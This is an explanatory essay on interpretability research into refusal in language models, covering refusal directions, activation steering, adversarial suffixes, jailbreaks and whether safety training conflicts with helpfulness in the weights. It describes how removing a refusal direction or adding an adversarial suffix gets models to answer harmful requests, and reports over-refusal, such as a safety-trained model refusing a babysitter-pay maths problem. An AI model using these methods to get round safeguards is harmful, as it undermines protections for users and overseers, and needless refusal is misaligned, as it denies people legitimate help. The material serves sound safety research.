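# Changing whether a language model refuses without changing its weights, and what this shows about conflict between safety and helpfulness

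## Refusal, weights and activations

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given passage. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further, partly to follow instructions and partly to decline some of them. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. In many models, refusal is easy to disturb. A researcher with access to the inside of a running model can make it stop refusing or make it refuse harmless requests, and a user who can only send messages can sometimes get past a refusal with a carefully constructed one. None of these methods changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. This bears on an old worry in AI safety, that training a model to be safe conflicts somewhere inside it with training it to be helpful. The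 implications depend on what training changes in a model and what happens inside the model when it processes a prompt.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text. The model predicts the next word, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. After this stage, the model can continue a passage in almost any style, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone refusing them. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to produce the behaviour they want. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests.

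*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this training in two stages. First, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a separate model scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Safety training used to teach a model to comply fully with safe prompts and refuse unsafe ones outright, so the model mostly learned to sort requests. Yuan and colleagues call this brittle. Two people can ask for the same information in different words, and a model that has learned to go by the asker's apparent intent may answer one and refuse the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on the reply rather than the request. Each reply gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their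 product, $r = h \cdot s$.

Invented numbers can illustrate this scoring. For a question where general information is acceptable but certain details are not, a full answer might have $h = 0.9$ but $s = 0$, so it scores 0. A curt refusal, with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, scores 0.1. A general answer that omits the details, with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$, scores 0.6, the highest of the three. If the question is about watering house plants, the full answer is also safe and scores 0.9, while the curt refusal still scores 0.1. When no part of a request is acceptable, the best reply is a refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative, because the scoring counts that as a kind of help.

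OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use. The model with the newer training was safer on requests that could be innocent or malicious, about as safe on plainly malicious or benign ones, and more helpful when its replies were safe. So at least part of the apparent tension between safety and helpfulness came from how developers had designed the safety training.

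Developers ask one model to be both safe and helpful because nobody would use a model that refused everything, even though it would never write anything dangerous. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It goes further and says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe from the company's point of view. The failures it lists include refusing a reasonable request by citing very unlikely harms, lecturing someone who did not ask for ethical guidance, and helping a person who has plainly shown an intention to hurt others. It adds that the vast majority of Claude's work, such as coding and writing, involves no fundamental conflict between safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, also includes both faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization among five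 values.

Developers therefore test the same model on both harmful and benign requests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the testing report that accompanies a release), Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal, meaning refusal of benign requests, among recent models. A model can evidently do well on both measures, at least on the requests in such tests.

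From here on, "refusal" means a reply in which the model itself declines on grounds of harm. This excludes requests blocked by classifiers, which are separate, smaller programs that companies run to screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that these classifiers stop some harmless uses too. The definition also excludes replies in which a model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer, which *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates from declining on grounds of harm.

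### One prompt, one pass

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and once training ends they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. In the formula $y = 3x + 2$, the 3 and the 2 are like weights. If $x = 5$, the result, 17, is like an activation. A different $x$ gives a different result, but the 3 and the 2 stay the same.

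*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes giving several chat models this harmless prompt: "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health." The software first wraps the prompt in markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply should begin. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. The table is part of the weights, so "yoga" gets the same list in every sentence. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The lists have hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

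These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the vector at "health" can gain information about yoga. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), about two-thirds of a model's parameters are in the feed-forward parts.

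Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. The running total at each position is the residual stream, an account that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $h_0$ is the vector from the table, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ add at that position, then the stream after layer $\ell$ is

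$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

leaving aside a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also do when they write the sum out. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, through which all the layers pass their results to one another, and they point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. One consequence matters a good deal for steering. A later layer receives only the total. If somebody slips an extra vector into the sum halfway up the stack, the layers above have no separate record of where it came from.

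After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more set of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities. For the yoga prompt, a likely first token is "Sure", and Google's Gemma 7B, one of the models in the study, did begin its reply that way. The software appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes the next one, until the reply is complete. The model generates a refusal the same way, except that it assigns high probability to an opening like "I'm sorry". The weights are identical in both cases, so the difference between a prompt that gets an answer and one that gets a refusal must show up in the activations.

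### Changing refusal without changing weights

The residual stream is a sum of vectors, so anyone with access to it can add another. This is one form of activation steering, which means changing activations during a run, usually by adding a fixed vector or removing the component along one direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) demonstrates adding a vector on GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019. Adding a vector for weddings to the model's activations made it write about weddings more than 90 per cent of the time at the best setting, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector, using the same prompts and weights.

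A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let the unit vector $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ stand for weddings, and let the activation at some position be $h = (5,\ 0)$. The component of $h$ along $v$, which measures how far the activation points in the wedding direction, is $v \cdot h = 3$. Adding $2v$ gives $(6.2,\ 1.6)$ and raises the component to 5. Removing the component means subtracting $(v \cdot h)\,v$, which gives $(3.2,\ -2.4)$ and brings the component to 0. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text has anything to do with weddings. Removal changes each activation in proportion to the size of its component, so it leaves an activation unchanged if the component is already zero.

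This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues report good support for a weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, and many counterexamples to the claim that all do.

A refusal direction is one along which the activations for refused requests differ from those for answered requests, and manipulating it must also change whether the model refuses. The second condition is needed because refused requests may also differ from answered ones in tone or vocabulary, and a direction that tracked only vocabulary might not affect the reply. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model declined the yoga question, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In their experiments, removing the direction led models to answer requests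 they normally refused.

"A refusal direction" is a safer term than "the refusal direction" because, as Barez and colleagues warn, finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that a model represents refusal only in that form, or that the direction captures everything the model represents about refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions needed as unsettled. The strength of the effect also varies between models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, adding such directions raised refusal sharply in a Llama model but much less in a Gemma model.

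The remaining way to change refusal with the weights fixed is to change the input. An adversarial input is text constructed to make a model behave against its training, and a successful one is often called a jailbreak. Some adversarial inputs are ordinary prose, and others are strings found by a search program. Because nobody interferes with the computation, the activations are those the weights produce from the text, whereas steering may create activations that no text would produce.

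### Who can do what

Steering requires altering activations while the model runs, which in practice only the model's developer or someone running the model themselves can do. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* acknowledges that its method is not immediately usable by people who can reach a model only through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and receive text back. This restriction barely applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, notes that developers cannot recall them after release and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking.

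Using an adversarial input requires only the ability to enter text into the model, but some methods of constructing one use a model's internals to guide the search.

Fine-tuning differs from all of these because it changes the weights. It requires examples, computing time, and either access to the weights or a company that will train them on a customer's behalf. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's computation to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. The paper recommends fine-tuning for broad, persistent changes and steering for local or temporary ones. A steered model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the steering stops, while a fine-tuned one keeps the new behaviour for every later user until somebody trains it again or restores an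 earlier copy.

| Intervention | What changes | Access needed to use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | Activations | The internals of a running model | As long as someone keeps applying it |
| Removing a component | Activations | The internals of a running model | As long as someone keeps applying it |
| Adversarial input | The text | A chat window or an API | As long as the text stays in the conversation |
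| Fine-tuning | Weights | The weights, or a service that trains them | Until someone changes the weights again |

In every row of the table except fine-tuning, the same weights yield a refusal in one run and compliance in the next, and the only difference is a vector or some extra text. If safety and helpfulness are objectives competing for the same weights, so that training for one damages the other, one might expect that undoing a refusal means undoing some of the training. Fine-tuning fits that expectation, but the other methods don't. The conflict may still be in the weights, since they determine how the model responds to the vector or the text, or it may arise only during a particular computation. Or perhaps a refusal that is so easily undone is just a weak safeguard, with no conflict behind it, and "conflict" has more than one sense.

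## What objective conflict means and how it is measured in weights

When researchers write that safety conflicts with helpfulness, they may mean that a model has to choose between helping and refusing on a particular request. They may mean that training for one objective undoes some of the training for the other. Or they may mean that safer models are worse at unrelated work, such as arithmetic. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a model even if the others are false.

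### Three senses of conflict

When a person asks a model for something its developer has trained it to decline, the reply cannot both provide the thing and withhold it. This is request-level conflict, and it follows from the request and the developer's policy, regardless of how the model was built. An assistant made of two programs with no shared weights, one that answers and one that declines, would still have to pick one. But a partial answer can often serve both helpfulness and safety, as OpenAI's scoring for GPT-5 allows.

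Gradient conflict concerns training. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an objective. Its gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_{\text{util}}$ the gradient for ordinary tasks, which many papers call utility. A step of size $\eta$ that improves utility changes the safety loss by about

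$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{util}}.$$

The step also improves safety if the dot product is positive and worsens it if the dot product is negative. The formula holds only to first order, meaning for steps so small that the slopes hardly change.

Several training methods detect this condition and correct it. The method in *NeuronGuard* (2026) checks the two gradients at each step of fine-tuning. When they conflict, it removes the part of one that opposes the other, choosing which to change at random so that it doesn't systematically favor either objective. For example, if $g_{\text{safe}} = (5, 0)$ and $g_{\text{util}} = (-3, 4)$, their dot product is $-15$. Removing the opposing part of $g_{\text{util}}$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and a step along that leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026)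 uses a different correction and proves that training converges to a Pareto-critical point, where no small change to the weights improves both objectives at once.

A capability cost, or "alignment tax", occurs when a model scores better on safety after training but worse on something else. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports a model that stayed safe on safety-related prompts while more than 30 per cent of its replies got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Some of those low scores are probably due to request-level conflict, since a refusal is bound to score badly for helpfulness. A drop in mathematics scores is clearer evidence of a capability cost, because mathematics problems don't call for refusal.

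*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) bases a training method on the intuitive idea that gradient conflict causes capability loss. The method computes gradients on small datasets for skills such as reasoning and coding, treats all combinations of those gradients as a "general-capability subspace", and tries to keep safety training out of that subspace.

The link is weaker in the other direction, where ordinary fine-tuning damages safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of a Llama model on small sets of harmless examples. They chose some sets at random and others because their gradients conflicted least with safety. The low-conflict sets did less damage in five of six comparisons, but models trained on them still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful test prompts, compared with 6 per cent or fewer before fine-tuning.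 Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it, and they favour an explanation based on the curvature of the loss function. However, their ranking is relative, so the least conflicting examples in a dataset may still conflict somewhat, and gradients change during training.

The phrase "competing objectives" comes from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They point out that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that these objectives can conflict. They propose that some jailbreaks work by setting safety against the other two. Because they trace the problem to the training objectives, they argue that larger models will not escape it. In their experiments, they sent prompts to GPT-4 and an early Claude model and recorded whether each one refused, with no access to weights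 or gradients. The results therefore show that a prompt can make different trained tendencies favour different replies. That could happen even if the gradients had never opposed each other, since a model may learn two habits without interference and only later receive a prompt that calls for both.

Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of jailbreaks, "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to cover some kind of input that the model can otherwise handle. This failure involves no conflict in any of these senses.

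### Three kinds of overlap

Papers that look for conflict in the weights often report that safety and helpfulness "overlap". This can mean that both objectives depend on the same weights, that training for each one changed the same weights, or that their gradients point in opposing directions.

A thermostat can show how sharing a parameter differs from conflicting over it. Two people share an office with one dial, $w$. One likes 19 degrees and the other 21, so their losses are $(w-19)^2$ and $(w-21)^2$, with gradients $2(w-19)$ and $2(w-21)$. When the dial is at 15, the gradients are $-8$ and $-12$, so both people want to turn it up and there is no conflict. At 20, the gradients are $2$ and $-2$, so a small turn in either direction helps one person and hurts the other. The dial matters to both people in each case, and both have moved it. Only the gradients reveal the disagreement, and they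 do so only when the dial is between 19 and 21, where every setting is Pareto-critical. If both people liked 20, they would share the dial just as fully but never disagree.

So finding shared weights is not enough to show conflict, and finding agreement early in training is not enough to rule it out.

Some of the best-known evidence on whether safety and helpfulness depend on the same parts of a model concerns neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward part computes before it adds its result to the residual stream. Each neuron has its own weights, so researchers often use neurons to study which parts of a model an objective depends on. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three models for harmlessness and separately for helpfulness, then ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. The rankings for safety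 and helpfulness were very similar, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to either.

Chen and colleagues then copied activations from one trained model into the other, at the roughly 15,000 neurons that mattered to both. Copying from the helpful model made the safe one more helpful and less safe, while copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. This held for all three models. They conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons.

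That goes further than counting shared neurons. But they measured both safety and helpfulness on a dataset built around harmful questions, where a safer reply will often be less helpful regardless of what the neurons do. A neuron could also take one value on harmful prompts and another on harmless ones, which would let a single model satisfy both objectives.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The helpful and harmless models shared about 50 per cent of their important neurons. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30 per cent, so chance could account for most of the sharing.

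Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained for both objectives lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons important to only one objective lowered it by little more than a point. Tanwar and Atanasova also copied in activations from each of the single-objective models and scored whether the two copies changed the results in the same direction ($+1$) or opposite directions ($-1$). On harmlessness tasks, the average for the shared neurons was $-0.5$, compared with $+0.375$ for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was $-0.039$, which is almost no pattern.

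### Scoring conflict head by head

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked whether conflict is concentrated in some of these heads. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and looked only at each head's query weights, which help determine what earlier text the head attends to.

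For each head $h$, they computed $g_{\text{safe}}$ from 500 harmful prompts and $g_{\text{util}}$ from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They defined the head's optimisation conflict as

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2}, \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

$O$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths, so a tiny gradient counts as much as a huge one.

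Gradients can clash in a head that hardly affects the model's answers. Cai and colleagues therefore switched off each head in turn and recorded how much the model's accuracy on general questions changed, and how much its refusal rate on harmful prompts changed. They ranked the heads on both and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. With $\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}$ for these ranks, the sensitivity term and the final conflict score are

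$$S(h) = \exp\left(\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}} - \tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad C(h) = O(h) \cdot S(h).$$

$S$ is large when general ability depends on a head and refusal does not. Here are three invented heads. The first two have the gradients from the earlier example, $(5, 0)$ and $(-3, 4)$. In the third, the utility gradient is $(3, 4)$ instead.

| Head | Cosine | $O$ | $\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}}$ | $\tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}$ | $S$ | $C$ |
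|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 0.40 |

Heads 2 and 3 get the same score, although the gradients conflict in head 2 and agree in head 3. A low $C$ predicts that safety training can change the head with little loss of helpfulness, but the objectives may still conflict there.

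The conflict in the real models was fairly mild. Among the quarter of heads with the highest $O$, the average $O$ was 0.63 for Llama, 0.57 for Qwen and 0.61 for Mistral. These averages correspond to cosines between about $-0.14$ and $-0.26$, which are much closer to a right angle than to direct opposition.

To test the score, Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by $C$ and split them into four equal groups. They then gave each model the same safety training, on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts, but let only one group of heads change. The number of trainable weights was also the same, so only the choice of heads differed. They also trained a random quarter of the heads, and all of them, for comparison. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics ("general") and the average rate of withstanding harmful prompts ("safety"), both in per cent.

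| Heads trained | Llama general | Llama safety | Qwen general | Qwen safety | Mistral general | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-$C$ quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-$C$ quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

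Training the lowest-scoring heads preserved more general ability than training the highest-scoring ones, by 5 points on Llama, 18 on Qwen and 13 on Mistral. This is good evidence that the loss of general ability from safety training depends on which weights it changes. On Mistral, some of the advantage came from a smaller improvement in safety, 15 points instead of 20.

Comparison with a random quarter of the heads suggests that selecting heads by score helped less than it first appeared. Training the random quarter kept only 2 to 4 points less general ability than training the lowest-scoring quarter, and it left Llama and Mistral slightly safer. For Llama and Qwen, most of the improvement over training every head came simply from training fewer of them. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91 per cent to between 30 and 36 per cent when Cai and colleagues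 trained any one of the three higher-scoring groups. A random quarter should draw about three-quarters of its heads from those groups, yet accuracy stayed at 71 per cent when it was trained, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few identifiable heads cause the loss.

Some of the lost "general ability" was over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. After training on every head, a model answered one word problem, about the number of frogs in two lakes, with a wrong number and no working. It refused to answer another, about a babysitter's pay. That refusal shows up in the accuracy figures as a loss of capability.

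Cai and colleagues also report how well the score predicted the points of general accuracy lost per point of safety gained. On Llama, the highest-scoring group of heads lost 0.41 points of accuracy for each point of safety, and the lowest-scoring group lost 0.19. The correlation between average $C$ and this ratio was 0.95 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral. These correlations are high, but each comes from only four groups. If the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would give a correlation of at least 0.73 in either direction 27 per cent of the time, and one of at least 0.95 in either direction 5 per cent of the time.

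Gradient direction alone predicted the performance drop less reliably. Grouping heads by $O$ instead of $C$ gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.96 with the overall drop, but for Llama the correlation with the drop on MMLU alone was $-0.13$. Evidently, knowing that two gradients point in different directions is little help in predicting what a model will lose unless one also knows how much the head matters.

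Which heads appear to have the least conflict depends on the questions used to compute the scores. When Cai and colleagues used mathematics problems instead of MMLU questions, the lowest-scoring heads were no longer the best ones to train. On Llama, training them left general accuracy at 54.7 per cent, against 62.1 per cent for the group with the next-lowest scores. Cai and colleagues suspect that switching off a single head underestimates its role in long calculations, because other heads can compensate for it. They also acknowledge that they left out the feed-forward parts, which contain most of the weights, and that conflict may shift during training.

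A second experiment tests gradient conflict more directly. Cai and colleagues retrained all the heads with PCGrad, an existing method that removes the opposing part of a gradient in much the same way as *NeuronGuard*. Llama's general accuracy after safety training rose from 36.8 to 59.7 per cent, with almost no loss of safety. On Qwen and Mistral it rose by 24 and 13 points, but safety was 12 and 14 points lower than with ordinary training. At least on Llama, then, much of the lost capability was avoidable. On the other two models, correcting the gradients may mostly have weakened the safety training.

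### Is there a stable safety region?

If safety depended on a particular set of weights, a developer could freeze those weights during later fine-tuning and train only the rest. Several groups have claimed to find such sets, called "safety regions". *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined four methods for finding them. One picks out individual weights, using either the SNIP or Wanda importance score. SafeNeuron picks out whole rows or columns of weight matrices, and SafeLayer a run of layers. NLSR works on the small matrices that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds to a model.

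Li and colleagues reasoned that a real safety region should stay the same whichever list of harmful questions researchers use to find it. They ran each method with ten datasets and compared the resulting regions by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. IoU ranges from 0, when no weight is in all ten regions, to 1, when the regions are identical.

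Most overlap values fell between 0.28 and 0.72, but NLSR gave 0.01 on a Mistral model. Li and colleagues could not reproduce SafeLayer's results well enough to identify a region. They describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

A ten-way IoU is a demanding measure because a weight must be selected for all ten datasets to count in the intersection. Ten random sets, each containing 1 per cent of a model's weights, would have an IoU of almost zero. The methods are therefore clearly finding weights that recur across datasets, but this doesn't show whether those weights have to do with safety in particular.

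Li and colleagues used each method on harmless questions to find a "utility region", removed those weights from every safety region, and compared the safety regions that remained. The IoU fell sharply. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron, and from between 0.57 and 0.72 to between 0.27 and 0.35 for Wanda.

The fall in IoU is informative because removing utility weights lowers the overlap only if the weights that the datasets shared were disproportionately ones that ordinary tasks also need. Suppose two datasets give the regions $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ and $\{1,2,3,6,7\}$, which share three of seven distinct weights, an IoU of 0.43. If ordinary tasks need weights 1, 2 and 3, removing them leaves $\{4,5\}$ and $\{6,7\}$, and the IoU falls to 0. If ordinary tasks need weights 4 and 6, removing them leaves $\{1,2,3,5\}$ and $\{1,2,3,7\}$, and the IoU rises to 0.6. The fall therefore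 suggests that much of what looked like a stable safety region was probably a set of weights that matter for nearly everything the model does.

The remaining overlap depends on the questions in the datasets. In one test with SafeNeuron, nine datasets came from the same source and one did not. The IoU fell by 3 per cent when the last dataset added was one of the nine, and by 24 per cent when it was the other one. When each dataset covered only one type of harm, SNIP and Wanda found more similar regions for more similar topics. The differences between regions might mean that the methods are unreliable, or that a model handles questions about drugs and questions about cybercrime with partly different weights, and IoU cannot distinguish these explanations.

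It also cannot detect conflict. Li and colleagues compared safety regions with one another and learned about utility only from the effect of removing it. Safety and utility may both depend on the same weight without conflicting, when its current value suits both.

### Is there a separate direction for safety?

Even if no individual weights are dedicated to safety, training could still store it separately as a particular combination of changes across the whole model, much as "north-east" is a single direction that uses both coordinates of a map. A collection of such directions forms a linear subspace. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights.

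They first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The difference is the total change from this training. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the difference into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. If safety had its own subspace, the leading directions would be a sensible place to look for it, and several proposed defences for fine-tuned models rely on those directions.

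Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples. They kept only the part of each new update that lay along the leading directions and compared it with equally large parts along random directions. With a quarter of the directions, Llama 3.2 1B got 21 per cent of its mathematics problems right, compared with 16 or 17 per cent for the random choices. The harmful update also had more effect along the leading directions, giving a harmfulness score of 3.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.05 to 3.11 for the random choices. Any change along the leading directions seems to have a large effect, whether helpful or harmful.

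They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and then removing the part of the update that lay along the leading directions. If the update had encoded harmfulness separately from mathematical ability, this should have made the models safer without hurting their mathematics. Instead, harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together.

A safety subspace might exist outside those leading directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates themselves. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the alignment and harmful updates, which might be expected to overlap most because one builds up safety and the other breaks it down. In models that they had fine-tuned specifically for safety, the largest overlap was between the mathematical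 and safety updates.

These comparisons show whether two kinds of training change the weights along the same lines, but not whether they push in opposite directions along those lines. An update and its exact reverse span the same subspace, so they overlap completely, just as two identical updates do. Mathematics and safety training could therefore overlap heavily whether they help each other, work against each other, or do some of both. Determining which is true would require the gradients, or at least the signs of the changes.

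Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable in some more complicated way. They also say their findings are compatible with activation steering. Adding a vector can control refusal in a given model, on a given range of prompts, even if the vector also affects other behaviour and stops working after further training. They argue against the stronger claim that safety occupies a stable subspace which developers could protect or edit without affecting anything else.

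## Evidence that refusal changes while the weights stay fixed

Researchers have found refusal surprisingly easy to control through a model's activations, even though safety may have no separate place in its weights. Most of this research builds on a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction in the activations controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

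### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi and colleagues randomly selected 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Chat models rarely refuse such requests, but adding the refusal direction to the models' activations made them refuse.

When Gemma 7B declined the yoga question, it said that the poses can strain the body and that nobody should attempt them without proper guidance. The vector was the same for every request, so the details about yoga must have come from the model's own processing of the prompt. The kind of reason the model gives depends on the vector. For one pair of prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, a direction specific to knowledge-based refusals made the model cite a lack of knowledge more, while a direction specific to safety refusals made it cite harm more.

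The opposite change, removing the component along the refusal direction, largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests. Refusal in these models therefore depends on that component, and adding the vector shows that a strong signal along the direction can also cause refusal. Neither experiment shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

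They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This misses refusals in unusual wording, and a reply without such a phrase may still be gibberish. They therefore had a second model check whether replies were harmful, and tested whether the altered models could still do ordinary tasks. For these tests of ordinary tasks, they used a weight edit that is mathematically equivalent to removing the component while the model runs. The table gives percentage scores for the largest model in each family.

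| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | 73.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

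Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. Every model's score fell by 1 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so Arditi and colleagues suggest that it comes close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

If the refusal signal interfered with ordinary work during a run, removing it should have improved the models' mathematics scores, but the largest gain was 1.5 points. However, safety training may also have damaged other weights, and removing one direction would not repair that damage. These results are therefore compatible with the large losses that Cai and colleagues measured after safety training.

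Refusal is not always easy to separate from other abilities. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's accuracy at moral judgements fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Removing random directions left accuracy at about 75 per cent, so the loss was not just a general effect of removing a direction. In Ai2's OLMo-3 7B, the corresponding scores differed by only two points.

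Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) extends the test to a 320-billion-parameter model, in which removing a random direction as a control left refusal unchanged. Later studies have found more than one direction that controls refusal, and in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) each direction raised refusal of harmful and benign requests together. All the experiments described here that read or change activations used open-weight models.

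### What an adversarial suffix changed

Steering might produce activations that no text could produce. Arditi and colleagues therefore also looked at an adversarial suffix, a string that someone adds to the end of a request to get past a refusal. Such strings usually make no sense to people.

They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests in three versions: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the chance that any added text would disturb the model. For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last position and the refusal direction. It was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

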